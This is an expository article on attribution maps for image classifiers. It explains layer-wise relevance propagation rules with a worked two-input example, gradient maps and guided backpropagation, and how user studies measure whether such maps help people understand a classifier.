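# Layer-wise relevance propagation, gradient maps and guided backpropagation: how they work and how well they help people

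## Attribution maps and the ways people can use them

An attribution map scores every pixel of an image by how much it counted toward one output of a neural network. People can view the map as a picture, with high scores in bright colours, to see which parts of a photograph mattered to the result. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), gradient maps and guided backpropagation are three ways of computing the scores. All three pass a signal backward through the network, from the output to the pixels, but they handle the signal differently along the way.

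Researchers want attribution maps because an image classifier can be right for bad reasons. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately built such a classifier. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It then labelled new photographs "wolf" whenever they had snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance. A map that highlights the snow should reveal the problem, but experiments on people are needed to find out whether those who see such a map learn something about the classifier.

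### What an image classifier computes

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical classifier that takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns a probability for each of 1,000 classes.

The network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the total through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −3 and inputs 0.5 and 0.2, the total is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the neuron's output is 0.4. If the second input rises to 0.5, the total is 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the output is zero. Training adjusts the weights, of which a network may have millions, until the final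 outputs match the labels of the training images.

In the early layers, each neuron receives only a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same set of weights, called a filter, at every position. Later layers combine the results over larger areas. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

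A map that explains the logit can differ from one that explains the probability. Suppose the logits are 4 for "husky" and 2 for "wolf", with no other classes. Softmax gives "husky" a probability of 88 percent. If the wolf logit drops to 0, the probability of "husky" rises to 98 percent, although the husky logit has not changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives this as the reason for using logits to generate artificial images that represent a class, and its maps also start from the logit.

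### What a map of pixel scores means

An attribution map is meant to show which pixels counted toward one particular output of a model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) formally defines an attribution as a list of numbers, one per input feature, each giving that feature's contribution to the prediction relative to a baseline input, such as an all-black image. Because each map concerns a single output, a photograph of a cat beside a dog has one map for the "cat" logit and another for the "dog" logit, and the two should look different.

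Saying that a pixel "counted toward" a score can mean that changing the pixel would change the score, or that the pixel contributed to the score the image received. Suppose a classifier's score is 3 times pixel A plus 1 times pixel B, and in one image A is 0 and B is 0.9. A small change to A would move the score three times as far as the same change to B, so A matters more by sensitivity. But B contributed all of this image's score, because A is 0. The distinction affects what a map can show. If black has the value 0, a map that multiplies sensitivity by pixel value can never highlight a black ball on a white background, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad*.

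The terms "sensitivity map", "saliency map", "pixel attribution map" and "heatmap" often refer to the same thing, though some writers use the first only for maps of sensitivity. Somebody also has to choose how to display the scores as colours. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few pixels with extreme scores can leave the rest of a map almost entirely black unless the scale is capped, for instance at the 99th percentile. Showing negative scores in their own colour, or dropping their minus signs, also changes how the map looks. Participants in an experiment are therefore judging a method together with these display choices.

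### The three methods and their rivals

Gradient maps for deep image classifiers date from 2013, when Simonyan and colleagues ranked pixels by how strongly a small change in each would alter the class score. They credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique from 2010. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation as a side product of work on simpler network designs. The method changes the gradient computation so that negative signals do not pass backward through a ReLU, and it is called "guided" because the higher layers add a guidance signal of their own. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP to measure how much each pixel counts for or against a class, with scores that add up to the output.

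Experiments on people usually pit these methods against some of the following:

- Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus used, slides a grey square across the image and records how far the class probability falls at each position.
- LIME greys out random sets of image patches, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses, and takes that model's weights as the scores. It comes from Ribeiro and colleagues.
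- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, credits each feature with the change in expected output when its value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image to the real one, and multiplies each pixel's total by how far that pixel changed. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed it.
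- SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the same image; Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50 copies.
- Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to weight that layer's activations, which gives a coarse map (14 by 14 cells in one common network) of the regions that favour a class.

Occlusion and LIME need only the classifier's outputs, but they take longer to run than a gradient map, which takes one backward pass. The Gradient's *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition* notes that scoring 100 regions by masking them one at a time takes about 100 times as long as one prediction.

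### Faithfulness and usefulness

An attribution map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model's output depends on, and useful to the extent that it improves a person's performance on a stated task. People tend to confuse the two, and distinguishing them resolves much of the disagreement about attribution maps.

An attribution map can be useful for a task without being faithful to the classifier. Suppose the wolf and husky classifier labels a husky as a wolf because of the snow around it. A map that highlights the snow and not the dog is faithful, but someone shown only the highlighted pixels couldn't name the animal. A second map, made by a program that traces the outlines in the photograph without using the classifier, would let anyone see that the animal is a dog. The second map is more useful for that task, but it isn't faithful, and a person who took it for an explanation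 would wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on the animal's shape. The snow map is more useful for predicting how the classifier will label the next photograph.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) note that a complete list of a network's weights is as faithful as an explanation can be, but no human can use it, while a drastic simplification is easy to understand but may mislead the reader. Ordinary gradient maps fall between these extremes. They often look like scattered specks, and Smilkov and colleagues allowed that the specks might be accurate, because pixels spread seemingly at random over the image could be central to the network's result.

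People can't tell whether an attribution map is correct just by looking at it. If the bright pixels fall on the background, either the method has failed or the classifier depends on the background, and the map looks the same in both cases. Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical test they could think of had some version of this problem, so they turned to axioms instead. Judging maps by how sensible they look also favors methods that hide a bad classifier's flaws.

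### What user studies measure

In studies of attribution maps, people do one of four tasks, and a good result on one task does not imply a good result on the others.

In a revealed-pixel task, participants see only the highest-scored pixels of an image, often with a few more added at each step, and try to identify what it shows. A method does well if people succeed with few pixels. Success shows that the top-ranked pixels contain what a person needs to recognise the image, but not that the network uses them, because the experimenter checks answers against the image's content and not the model's behaviour. The task inherently favours maps that trace outlines.

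In a prediction task, people forecast the model's output. Colin and colleagues ran theirs in three rounds. In each round, participants studied five images together with the classifier's output and a map, then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images. The score is the participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who trained without maps, so 75 percent against 60 percent gives 1.25. The new images came without maps because a map can reveal the answer. For example, if a method coloured every wolf prediction red, participants could forecast perfectly without learning how the classifier works. Of the four tasks, this one comes closest to testing faithfulness and usefulness together, since a misleading map and an unreadable one should both lead to poor forecasts.

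An attribution map shows where the important pixels are, but not what about them matters. Someone who learns that a classifier relies on a fox's ears still does not know whether pointed or broad ears favour the class. When maps don't help people predict a classifier's output, the scores may therefore be accurate but the wrong kind of information for the task. Some studies use coarser prediction tasks. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025), participants estimated what percentage of a class the classifier gets right and chose which of six images it would label correctly.

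People most often think of using these maps to find flaws in a model. To test this use, experimenters plant a defect and check whether participants find it. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten predictions of the snow classifier, two of them for animals on the "wrong" background, to students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. They asked the students whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then answered again with LIME explanations beside the pictures. In a similar design, people choose the better of two classifiers. Success shows that a map can expose the kind of defect that was planted, which is usually easy to locate in the picture, as snow is. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels any sepia-toned photograph "retro", which no selection of image patches could explain because the tint covers the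 whole picture.

Participants can also rate how clear or satisfying they find a map, or how much they trust it or the classifier. Kares and colleagues used five-point scales with items such as whether the maps are useful for evaluating the classifier. Ratings are easy to collect and are relevant to whether people would choose to use a tool, but they are a poor measure of understanding. In the same experiment, ratings were similar across three methods while performance differed. Maximising trust is also an odd goal, because a good explanation of the snow classifier would lower people's trust in it.

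### No-map groups and control maps

If people who have seen maps predict a classifier's answers correctly 75 percent of the time, the maps may not be the reason. A decent classifier is usually right, so a person who ignores the maps and names the animal in the image will usually match it. A group that sees no maps shows how well people predict with common sense alone. Where they could, Colin and colleagues also chose images so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, and naming the right animal would match its answer only half the time.

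People who see a map may do better than the no-map group just because a colourful overlay makes them look longer or try harder, whatever it depicts. To test for this, researchers can show another group a control map, which carries no information about the model. Colin and colleagues used a map computed from the photograph alone that marks what tends to catch the eye. If the no-map group scores 60 percent, the control group 66 and the real-map group 75, then 6 of the 15 points gained come from having any map at all. A control map can also do harm. In their wolf and husky experiment, the control group scored lower than the no-map group. A study that compared real maps only with control maps would then overstate the benefit, so it is safer to include both groups.

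A revealed-pixel task needs similar controls, one that reveals pixels at random and one that reveals pixels chosen by an edge detector that doesn't use the network. If a method doesn't beat the edge detector, its success may have nothing to do with the classifier.

Many studies lack a comparison needed to judge how much the explanations help. Ribeiro and colleagues questioned the same 27 students before and after showing them explanations. The number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25, but no group saw the photographs twice without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look. Kares and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning separate groups to Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation, but they had no group without maps. They also displayed each method's maps in the usual way, with Grad-CAM's colours over a clearly visible photograph and guided backpropagation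 on an empty background below the original image. Their experiment can therefore rank the three maps as people commonly see them, but it can't show whether any of them helps more than looking at the photographs alone.

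## How layer-wise relevance propagation computes its scores

LRP divides a network's output score among the pixels one layer at a time. A rule splits the output neuron's score among the neurons in the layer below, then splits each neuron's share among the neurons below it, and so on down to the pixels. Each neuron's or pixel's share is its relevance. Researchers have proposed several splitting rules, and for the same network and image, one rule can count a pixel for the output while another counts it against.

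### The general step

The user first picks a class to explain. LRP sets the relevance of that class's output neuron to its logit and the relevance of all other output neurons to zero. The choice of class matters most when the classifier is wrong. If it labels a husky "wolf", a map that starts from the wolf logit shows what led to the error, while one from the husky logit shows the evidence the network found for the right answer. Samek, Arras and colleagues normally start from the predicted class in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, whereas the code in TU Berlin's LRP tutorial starts from the correct one.

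Every later step applies a formula of this kind:

```
R_j = Σ_k ( a_j w_jk / Σ_i a_i w_ik ) R_k
```

Here k is a neuron whose relevance R_k is already known, and j is a neuron or pixel one layer below. The activation a_j is the value j passed upward when the network classified the image, and w_jk is the weight on the connection from j to k. Their product is what j contributed to k's total. The fraction is j's share of all contributions to k, and the outer sum adds up the relevance j receives from all the neurons it feeds into. This basic rule is called LRP-0, or LRP-z in some papers. An input gets a large share only if it is active and its weight is large, so a visible object gets no relevance if the network doesn't use it.

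For any one neuron k, the fractions add up to one, because the denominator is the sum of all the numerators. The inputs of k therefore receive, between them, exactly the relevance that k held. Adding this up over a whole layer gives

```
Σ_j R_j = Σ_k ( Σ_j a_j w_jk / Σ_i a_i w_ik ) R_k = Σ_k R_k
```

The total relevance stays the same from each layer to the next, so the pixel scores add up to the logit. This property, called conservation, puts the scores in the same units as the logit. If the logit is 10, a pixel with relevance 2 accounts for a fifth of it.

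Conservation alone doesn't make a map informative. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives two useless maps that satisfy conservation. One spreads the output evenly over all pixels, and the other assigns all of it to the first pixel. A map's information about the network therefore depends on the rule used to divide the output among the pixels.

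### A small network worked through

The following network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

```
h1 = ReLU(3·x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
f  = 2·h2 − h1
```

For x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, the hidden neurons take the values h1 = 1 and h2 = 3, and the output is f = 6 − 1 = 5.

LRP-0 starts with a relevance of 5 at the output. h2 contributes 6 to f and h1 contributes −1, for a total of 5. So h2 receives 6/5 of the relevance, which is 6, and h1 receives −1/5 of it, which is −1.

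The next step splits these two amounts between the inputs. The contributions to h2 are 1 from x1 and 2 from x2, so x1 receives a third of h2's relevance, or 2, and x2 receives two thirds, or 4. The contributions to h1 are 3 from x1 and −2 from x2, which total 1. Since h1 has a relevance of −1, x1 receives 3 × (−1) = −3 and x2 receives (−2) × (−1) = 2. Altogether, x1 receives 2 − 3 = −1 and x2 receives 4 + 2 = 6. The two scores add up to 5.

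According to LRP-0, then, x1 counted against the output. But setting x1 to 0 lowers the output from 5 to 4, which suggests that x1 counted in its favour. The two results are consistent because the effect of x1 changes as it rises. Between 0 and 2/3, x1 increases the output through h2 alone, because h1 stays at zero. Above 2/3, h1 becomes active and lowers the output faster than h2 raises it. At x1 = 1, a small increase therefore lowers the output, and LRP-0 reflects this local behaviour because in ReLU networks it gives the same scores as gradient×input.

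### What biases and stabilisers absorb

Most networks also add a constant, called a bias, to each neuron's total. Samek and colleagues include it in the denominator, so some relevance goes to the bias instead of the pixels. If h2 had a bias of 1, its total would be 4, so x1 would receive a quarter of its relevance, x2 half, and the bias the remaining quarter. With a bias of −1, the total would be 2, and the inputs would together receive one and a half times h2's relevance. For this reason Samek and colleagues describe conservation as approximate.

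LRP-0 also becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 5 and −4.99 from two inputs. The total is 0.01, so the rule multiplies the neuron's relevance by 500 for the first input and by −499 for the second. A barely active neuron then sends large scores of opposite sign down to the pixels.

The LRP-ε rule prevents this by adding a small number, ε, to the size of the denominator:

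```
R_j = Σ_k ( a_j w_jk / (Σ_i a_i w_ik + ε · sign(Σ_i a_i w_ik)) ) R_k
```

With ε = 0.1, the factors in this case shrink from 500 and −499 to about 45.5 and −45.4. Together the inputs receive about 9 percent of the neuron's relevance, and ε absorbs the rest. A neuron whose contributions sum to 10 would lose only 1 percent. The rule removes relevance mainly where contributions are small or cancel each other out, which leaves a sparser and less noisy map.

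In the small network, setting ε to 1 (far larger than usual, to make the effect visible) gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of about 3.33. The scores now add up to only two-thirds of the output, and x1 no longer seems to matter.

### Rules that favour positive contributions

Two further rules treat positive and negative contributions differently. LRP-γ increases every positive weight by a factor of 1 + γ before it computes the shares:

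```
R_j = Σ_k ( a_j (w_jk + γ w_jk⁺) / Σ_i a_i (w_ik + γ w_ik⁺) ) R_k
```

Here w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With γ = 1, positive weights count double. At the output of the small network, h2 now contributes 12 and h1 still contributes −1, so h2 receives 12/11 of the relevance, about 5.45, and h1 receives about −0.45. At h2 the shares remain one third and two thirds, so x1 receives 1.82 and x2 receives 3.64. At h1 the contributions become 6 and −2, so x1 receives 6/4 of −0.45, or −0.68, and x2 receives 0.23. The final scores are about 1.14 for x1 and 3.86 for x2.

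LRP-αβ separates the positive contributions from the negative ones completely and divides relevance within each group:

```
R_j = Σ_k ( α (a_j w_jk)⁺ / Σ_i (a_i w_ik)⁺ − β (a_j w_jk)⁻ / Σ_i (a_i w_ik)⁻ ) R_k
```

Here ⁺ keeps only positive contributions and ⁻ only negative ones. The parameters must satisfy α − β = 1, with β at least zero. A name such as α2β1 means α = 2 and β = 1. Some papers move the minus sign into β and write α + β = 1 instead.

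The most common setting, α1β0, ignores negative contributions. For non-negative inputs, it is the same as the z⁺ rule, and LRP-γ approaches it as γ grows. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) points out that it is also the same as Excitation Backprop. In the small network, all 5 units of relevance go to h2 because h1 contributes negatively to the output. Then h2 passes a third to x1 and two thirds to x2, giving them scores of about 1.67 and 3.33.

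| Rule | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 1.14 | 3.86 | 5 |
| α1β0 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |
| α2β1 | −3.33 | 18.33 | 15 |

The scores sum to the output of 5 under LRP-0, LRP-γ and α1β0, but x1's score is negative under LRP-0 and positive under the other two. Checking only the sum would therefore not reveal which rule produced the scores.

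The α2β1 scores add up to 15 because the condition α − β = 1 guarantees conservation only for neurons with both positive and negative contributions. Both inputs contribute positively to h2, so the formula doubles h2's relevance and subtracts nothing. We can still use the scores to rank the pixels, but they are no longer shares of the logit.

The αβ rule can also give relevance the wrong sign. If α1β0 starts from a negative logit, all the relevance it passes down is negative, even for pixels that pushed the logit up. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, warn that this can happen when the rule is used throughout the network.

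### Rules for the first layer

LRP-γ and LRP-αβ assume that a layer's inputs are never negative. This is true after a ReLU, but many networks rescale pixel values to a range that includes negative numbers, so LRP uses separate rules for the first layer.

The z^B rule uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can take. For a positive weight, it replaces the contribution x·w with (x − lowest)·w, and for a negative weight with (x − highest)·w. Each contribution is then the amount by which x·w exceeds its lowest possible value, so none can be negative. This means a black ball on a white background can receive relevance. If pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and a neuron has a weight of −1 on a black pixel, LRP-0 computes a contribution of zero, but z^B computes (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1.

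For inputs with no fixed range, the w² rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the input values. Montavon and colleagues compared it with z^B on a network with one hidden layer, trained to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Both rules put most of the relevance on the digit to be detected, and both produced blurred maps. The z^B maps covered the digit and lined up with it, while the w² maps were slightly out of line with its strokes.

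The flat rule gives every input of a neuron an equal share of the neuron's relevance, whatever the input's value or weight. It shows which area of the image fed into an important neuron, but not which pixels within that area mattered. Users sometimes apply it to several of the lowest layers to get a coarser map that is easier to read.

### Why practitioners combine rules

Early applications of LRP used one rule throughout the network. With LRP-0, this produces noisy maps in deep networks because the slope of the output changes erratically between almost identical images, an effect called shattered gradients that worsens as layers are added. With α1β0, the maps are smooth but barely depend on the class being explained. In an example from Kohlbrenner and colleagues, a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat, the "dog" and "cat" maps highlight the same areas.

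A composite uses different rules at different depths. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe current best practice as using LRP-ε or LRP-0 for the fully connected layers near the output, αβ for the convolutional layers below them, and often the flat rule for the input layer. Near the output, negative contributions help to separate the classes, since evidence for a dog can count against "cat". A single pixel's effect is hard to isolate because so many nonlinear layers lie between it and the output. Samek and colleagues argue that in the lower layers it is more practical to assign relevance to groups of pixels, which a preference for positive contributions encourages.

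In the small network, a composite of LRP-0 at the output and α1β0 below it gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 4. LRP-0 keeps the negative relevance of h1, and α1β0 then assigns all of it to x1, the only input that contributed positively to h1.

Layers without ordinary weights need separate treatment. A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest of several values, and LRP assigns all the relevance to that value. After training, batch normalisation rescales a layer's values by fixed factors, so users merge it into the neighbouring layer before running LRP. Whatever the combination of rules, a map takes about as long to compute as one backward pass.

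Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested whether composites locate objects better than single rules do. They measured the fraction of a map's positive relevance that fell inside a box people had drawn around the object. One test used CaffeNet, a fairly shallow network, and about 10,000 photographs from the Pascal VOC collection, which often show several kinds of object. The other used VGG-16, a deeper network, and 50,000 ImageNet photographs, each labelled with one class.

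| Method | Pascal VOC, CaffeNet | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Composite with α2β1 and flat | 53.2% | 71.4% |
| Composite with α1β0 and flat | 53.5% | 69.0% |
| LRP-0 throughout | 48.0% | 63.2% |
| α1β0 throughout | 40.3% | 69.9% |
| Guided backpropagation | 47.0% | 71.0% |
| Even spread over all pixels | 32.2% | 54.7% |

The composites were clearly ahead on Pascal VOC. On ImageNet, the best composite beat guided backpropagation by less than half a percentage point, and the α1β0 composite did worse than guided backpropagation. Kohlbrenner and colleagues prefer a second measure, which gives more weight to small objects. Both composites beat guided backpropagation on that measure in both tests. Among the single rules, LRP-0 did better than α1β0 on Pascal VOC but worse on ImageNet.

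Scoring maps this way assumes that the classifier relied on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested this by covering either the object or its surroundings with a uniform colour. Covering the object lowered the class's logit more, so the assumption was reasonable on average, but it would fail for the snow classifier.

The best combination also depends on the network and the data. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet, while α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. LRP-ε works well for text, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), which also covers the extra rules that attention layers need. Samek and colleagues suggest α1β0 in every hidden layer as a default for an unfamiliar ReLU network, partly because it has no parameter to tune. It had done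 better than a composite in a network that answers questions about images.

Recommendations differ on which layers should use LRP-γ. Samek and colleagues recommend it for convolutional layers, while *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) lists it among the rules for higher layers. According to the same paper, the main problem with these variants is that users must tune parameters or mix rules for each dataset, and it proposes a new form of LRP in response. *EVO-LRP* (2025) keeps the existing rules and uses an evolutionary search to set them.

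### The deep Taylor justification

Bach and colleagues chose their original rules largely because they conserved relevance and worked in practice. In 2015, Montavon and colleagues introduced deep Taylor decomposition, an attempt to derive such rules from a mathematical principle.

Deep Taylor decomposition uses the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by a straight line, or by a flat surface when there are several inputs. To explain a neuron's value, the method finds nearby input values, together called a root point, at which the neuron's value just reaches zero. Each input's contribution is the difference between its actual value and its value at the root point, multiplied by the slope for that input. Finding a good root point for an entire deep network is difficult, so the method finds one for each neuron separately and combines the results layer by layer.

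The choice of root point determines the LRP rule. In the small network, h1 equals 3·x1 − x2, which is 1 at the input (1, 2). There are many places where it reaches zero:

- Lowering only x1, the input with the positive weight, leads to the root point (2/3, 2). All of h1's value then goes to x1, as under α1β0.
- The nearest root point is (0.7, 2.1), which assigns 0.9 to x1 and 0.1 to x2, as under the w² rule.
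- The root point (0, 0) assigns 3 to x1 and −2 to x2, as under LRP-0.

To continue into deeper layers, the method also assumes that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a constant. Samek and colleagues defend this as a local approximation, arguing that the supposed constant depends on the activations only through sums over many neurons, which reduce the effect of any one of them.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, dispute that the theory makes LRP's explanations reliable. A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions, and within each region the network's output changes at a constant rate. The Taylor approximation is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf proved that working layer by layer doesn't enlarge these regions, and the usual rules don't guarantee that the root points stay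 inside them.

They checked this on a small network with random weights and 1,000 random inputs. If the theory held, every root point would have the same slope as the original input. With LRP-γ at γ = 1, only 38.7 percent did, and none of the four rules they tested reached 100 percent. Even in a tiny, untrained network, one counterexample is enough to refute a general guarantee, and deeper networks can have far more regions.

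Sixt and Landgraf also object that root points can be chosen too freely. If the root points stay fixed while the input varies slightly, the method reduces to a form of gradient×input, which it was supposed to improve on. If the root points may vary with the input, they showed that a suitable choice can justify any map. The theory therefore gives no principled way to select a rule. They quote advice from LRP's own developers to inspect the network's layers and "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him".

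The objection applies only to the derivation. LRP-0 still conserves relevance, and a composite of rules may still locate objects well. But LRP's connection to Taylor's theorem is not a reason to trust its maps, so evidence for trusting them has to come from experiments.

Deep Taylor decomposition covers only the α1β0 case of the αβ rule. In 2026, *Playing the Network Backward* gave a different mathematical account, in which two players move backward through the network and their optimal strategies reproduce the αβ scores. This account describes exactly what the rule computes, but it doesn't establish that α2β1 gives a better explanation than α1β0.

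### LRP as a family of methods

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sort attribution methods by the mathematical choices behind them, such as the baseline image for Integrated Gradients or the way of altering the input for LIME. For LRP, the defining choice is a conservation rule, which passes a fixed quantity back through the network. *Playing the Network Backward* groups LRP with gradients and the special rules for transformers as "backward attribution methods".

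These categories help distinguish LRP from LIME, but they hide large differences between LRP rules. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, studied how quickly the average of the maps for many altered copies of an image converges. Their bounds depend on the size of the network's weights for LRP-ε and gradient methods, but not for LRP-β, a version of the αβ rule.

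LRP is therefore a family of methods, and a user study tests one member of it. If participants see maps made with LRP-0 throughout a ReLU network, they are in effect judging gradient×input. If the maps use α1β0 throughout and start from a positive logit, they contain no negative scores, so participants never see evidence against a class. A poor result for either setting is weak evidence about a composite. To interpret such a study, a reader needs to know the rule used in each layer, the parameter values and the class whose logit was the starting point.

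*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares four propagation rules (LRP-ε, z⁺, LRP-γ and LRP-αβ) on the same trained network and test examples, so any difference between the explanations must come from the rules. A user study with the same design could show whether the choice of rule changes how well people perform.

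## How gradient maps and guided backpropagation differ from LRP

A gradient map shows how the logit would respond to a small change in each pixel, whereas LRP divides the computed logit among the pixels. Guided backpropagation follows the gradient computation but discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass. The three methods can rank the same pixels differently, although LRP-0 and the gradient are closely related in ReLU networks.

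### Small changes and shares of the score

The gradient of a logit is a list of slopes, one per input. In the small network from the previous section, f = 2·h2 − h1, with h1 = ReLU(3·x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2). At x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, raising x1 by 0.01 raises h1 by 0.03 and h2 by 0.01. The output changes by 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01, so the slope for x1 is −1. Raising x2 by 0.01 lowers h1 by 0.01 and raises h2 by 0.01. The output changes by 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03, so the slope for x2 is 3 and the gradient is (−1, 3).

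Simonyan and colleagues used a linear approximation to justify relying on these slopes. Near a given image, the logit behaves almost like a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the slopes are the weights. They dropped the minus signs and, because a colour image has three values per pixel, kept the largest of the three slopes. A pixel with slopes of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 gets a score of 0.7. The resulting map shows which pixels could change the logit most, but not in which direction.

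Slopes and shares can rank inputs in opposite orders. In the earlier two-pixel classifier, the pixel with the steeper slope contributed nothing because its value was 0. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues call slopes "local" attributions and scores for each input's contribution "global" attributions in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

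Gradient×input turns slopes into contributions by multiplying each slope by the pixel's value. In a linear model these contributions are exact because the slopes never change. In a neural network the slope at a pixel's current value may differ from the slope at lower values, and attribution methods handle this differently.

### Why gradient maps of deep networks look noisy

Part of the noise comes from the ReLUs, which make slopes jump. In the small network, the slope for x1 is 2 until x1 reaches 2/3, then drops to −1. A deep network has many such jumps, which cause the shattered gradients that also make LRP-0 maps noisy.

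In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how depth affects the gradient in untrained networks that take a single number as input. As the input varied, the gradient changed gradually in a network with one hidden layer but erratically in one with 24 layers. They proved that in a plain ReLU network with random weights, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with every layer, so ten layers reduce it to about a thousandth. Connections that skip layers make this decline much slower. The proof covers untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the problem.

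Taking a derivative also magnifies small, rapid fluctuations. Suppose a score includes a ripple of 0.01·sin(1000x). The ripple changes the score by at most 0.01, but its slope swings between −10 and 10. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) proves that gradients amplify rapid fluctuations, while averaging over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, damps them. The amount of noise determines which fluctuations remain. It also shows that a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients can give contradictory maps of the same image at two noise levels.

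*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) traced the specks within a single gradient map mainly to max-pooling. On the way back through a max-pooling layer, the whole signal goes to the position that held the largest value and its neighbours get nothing, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. In the ResNet50 network, fine-grained noise increased sharply at each max-pooling layer, even before training. Average pooling, which spreads the signal over all the positions, produced less noise. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still gives pooling as the likely reason that gradient methods perform poorly on convolutional networks.

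Muzellec and colleagues then filtered the finest detail out of the gradients. The filtered gradients predicted the network's response to small changes almost as well as the originals. This suggests that most of the specks carry little information about the network, although Smilkov and colleagues had left open the possibility that they were accurate.

### The backward step at a ReLU

Guided backpropagation combines the gradient with an older method, DeconvNet (short for deconvolutional network). Zeiler and Fergus designed DeconvNet to run a network's layers in reverse and reconstruct the image pattern that had activated a chosen neuron. Simonyan and colleagues showed that DeconvNet's backward steps are the same as the gradient's in convolutional and max-pooling layers and differ only at the ReLUs.

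Let z be the total that a ReLU received when the network classified the image, and let s be the signal now arriving from the layer above. The three methods pass s down under different conditions and otherwise pass down zero:

```
gradient:                 pass s if z > 0
DeconvNet:                pass s if s > 0
guided backpropagation:   pass s if z > 0 and s > 0
```

For example, signals of 2 and −1 have these effects:

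| Neuron | Signal from above | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Active | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Inactive | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient's condition follows from calculus, because an inactive neuron stays at zero when the input changes slightly and so can't affect the output. Zeiler and Fergus chose theirs because activations after a ReLU are never negative, and they wanted the reconstructed activations to be non-negative too.

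DeconvNet ignores which neurons were active. Its only link to the particular image is a record of which positions held the maximum at each max-pooling layer. Springenberg and colleagues had built a network without max-pooling, and DeconvNet failed to produce recognisable structures from that network's higher layers. They restored the link to the image by adding the gradient's condition, and kept DeconvNet's condition because negative signals come from neurons that lower the activation being visualised. They acknowledged that the result is not a true gradient.

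In the small network, h2 receives a signal of 2 and h1 receives −1. Both neurons are active, so the gradient passes both signals, while DeconvNet and guided backpropagation discard the −1. The remaining signal passes from h2 to each input with a weight of 1, which gives scores of (2, 2). These scores omit the inputs' effects through h1. For example, x2 raises the output partly by lowering h1, but its score doesn't include that effect.

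A guided backpropagation map can still contain negative scores, because there is no ReLU between the first layer's weights and the pixels. Versions of the method can also differ in where they apply the modified step. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tried applying it at every ReLU and only in the convolutional layers.
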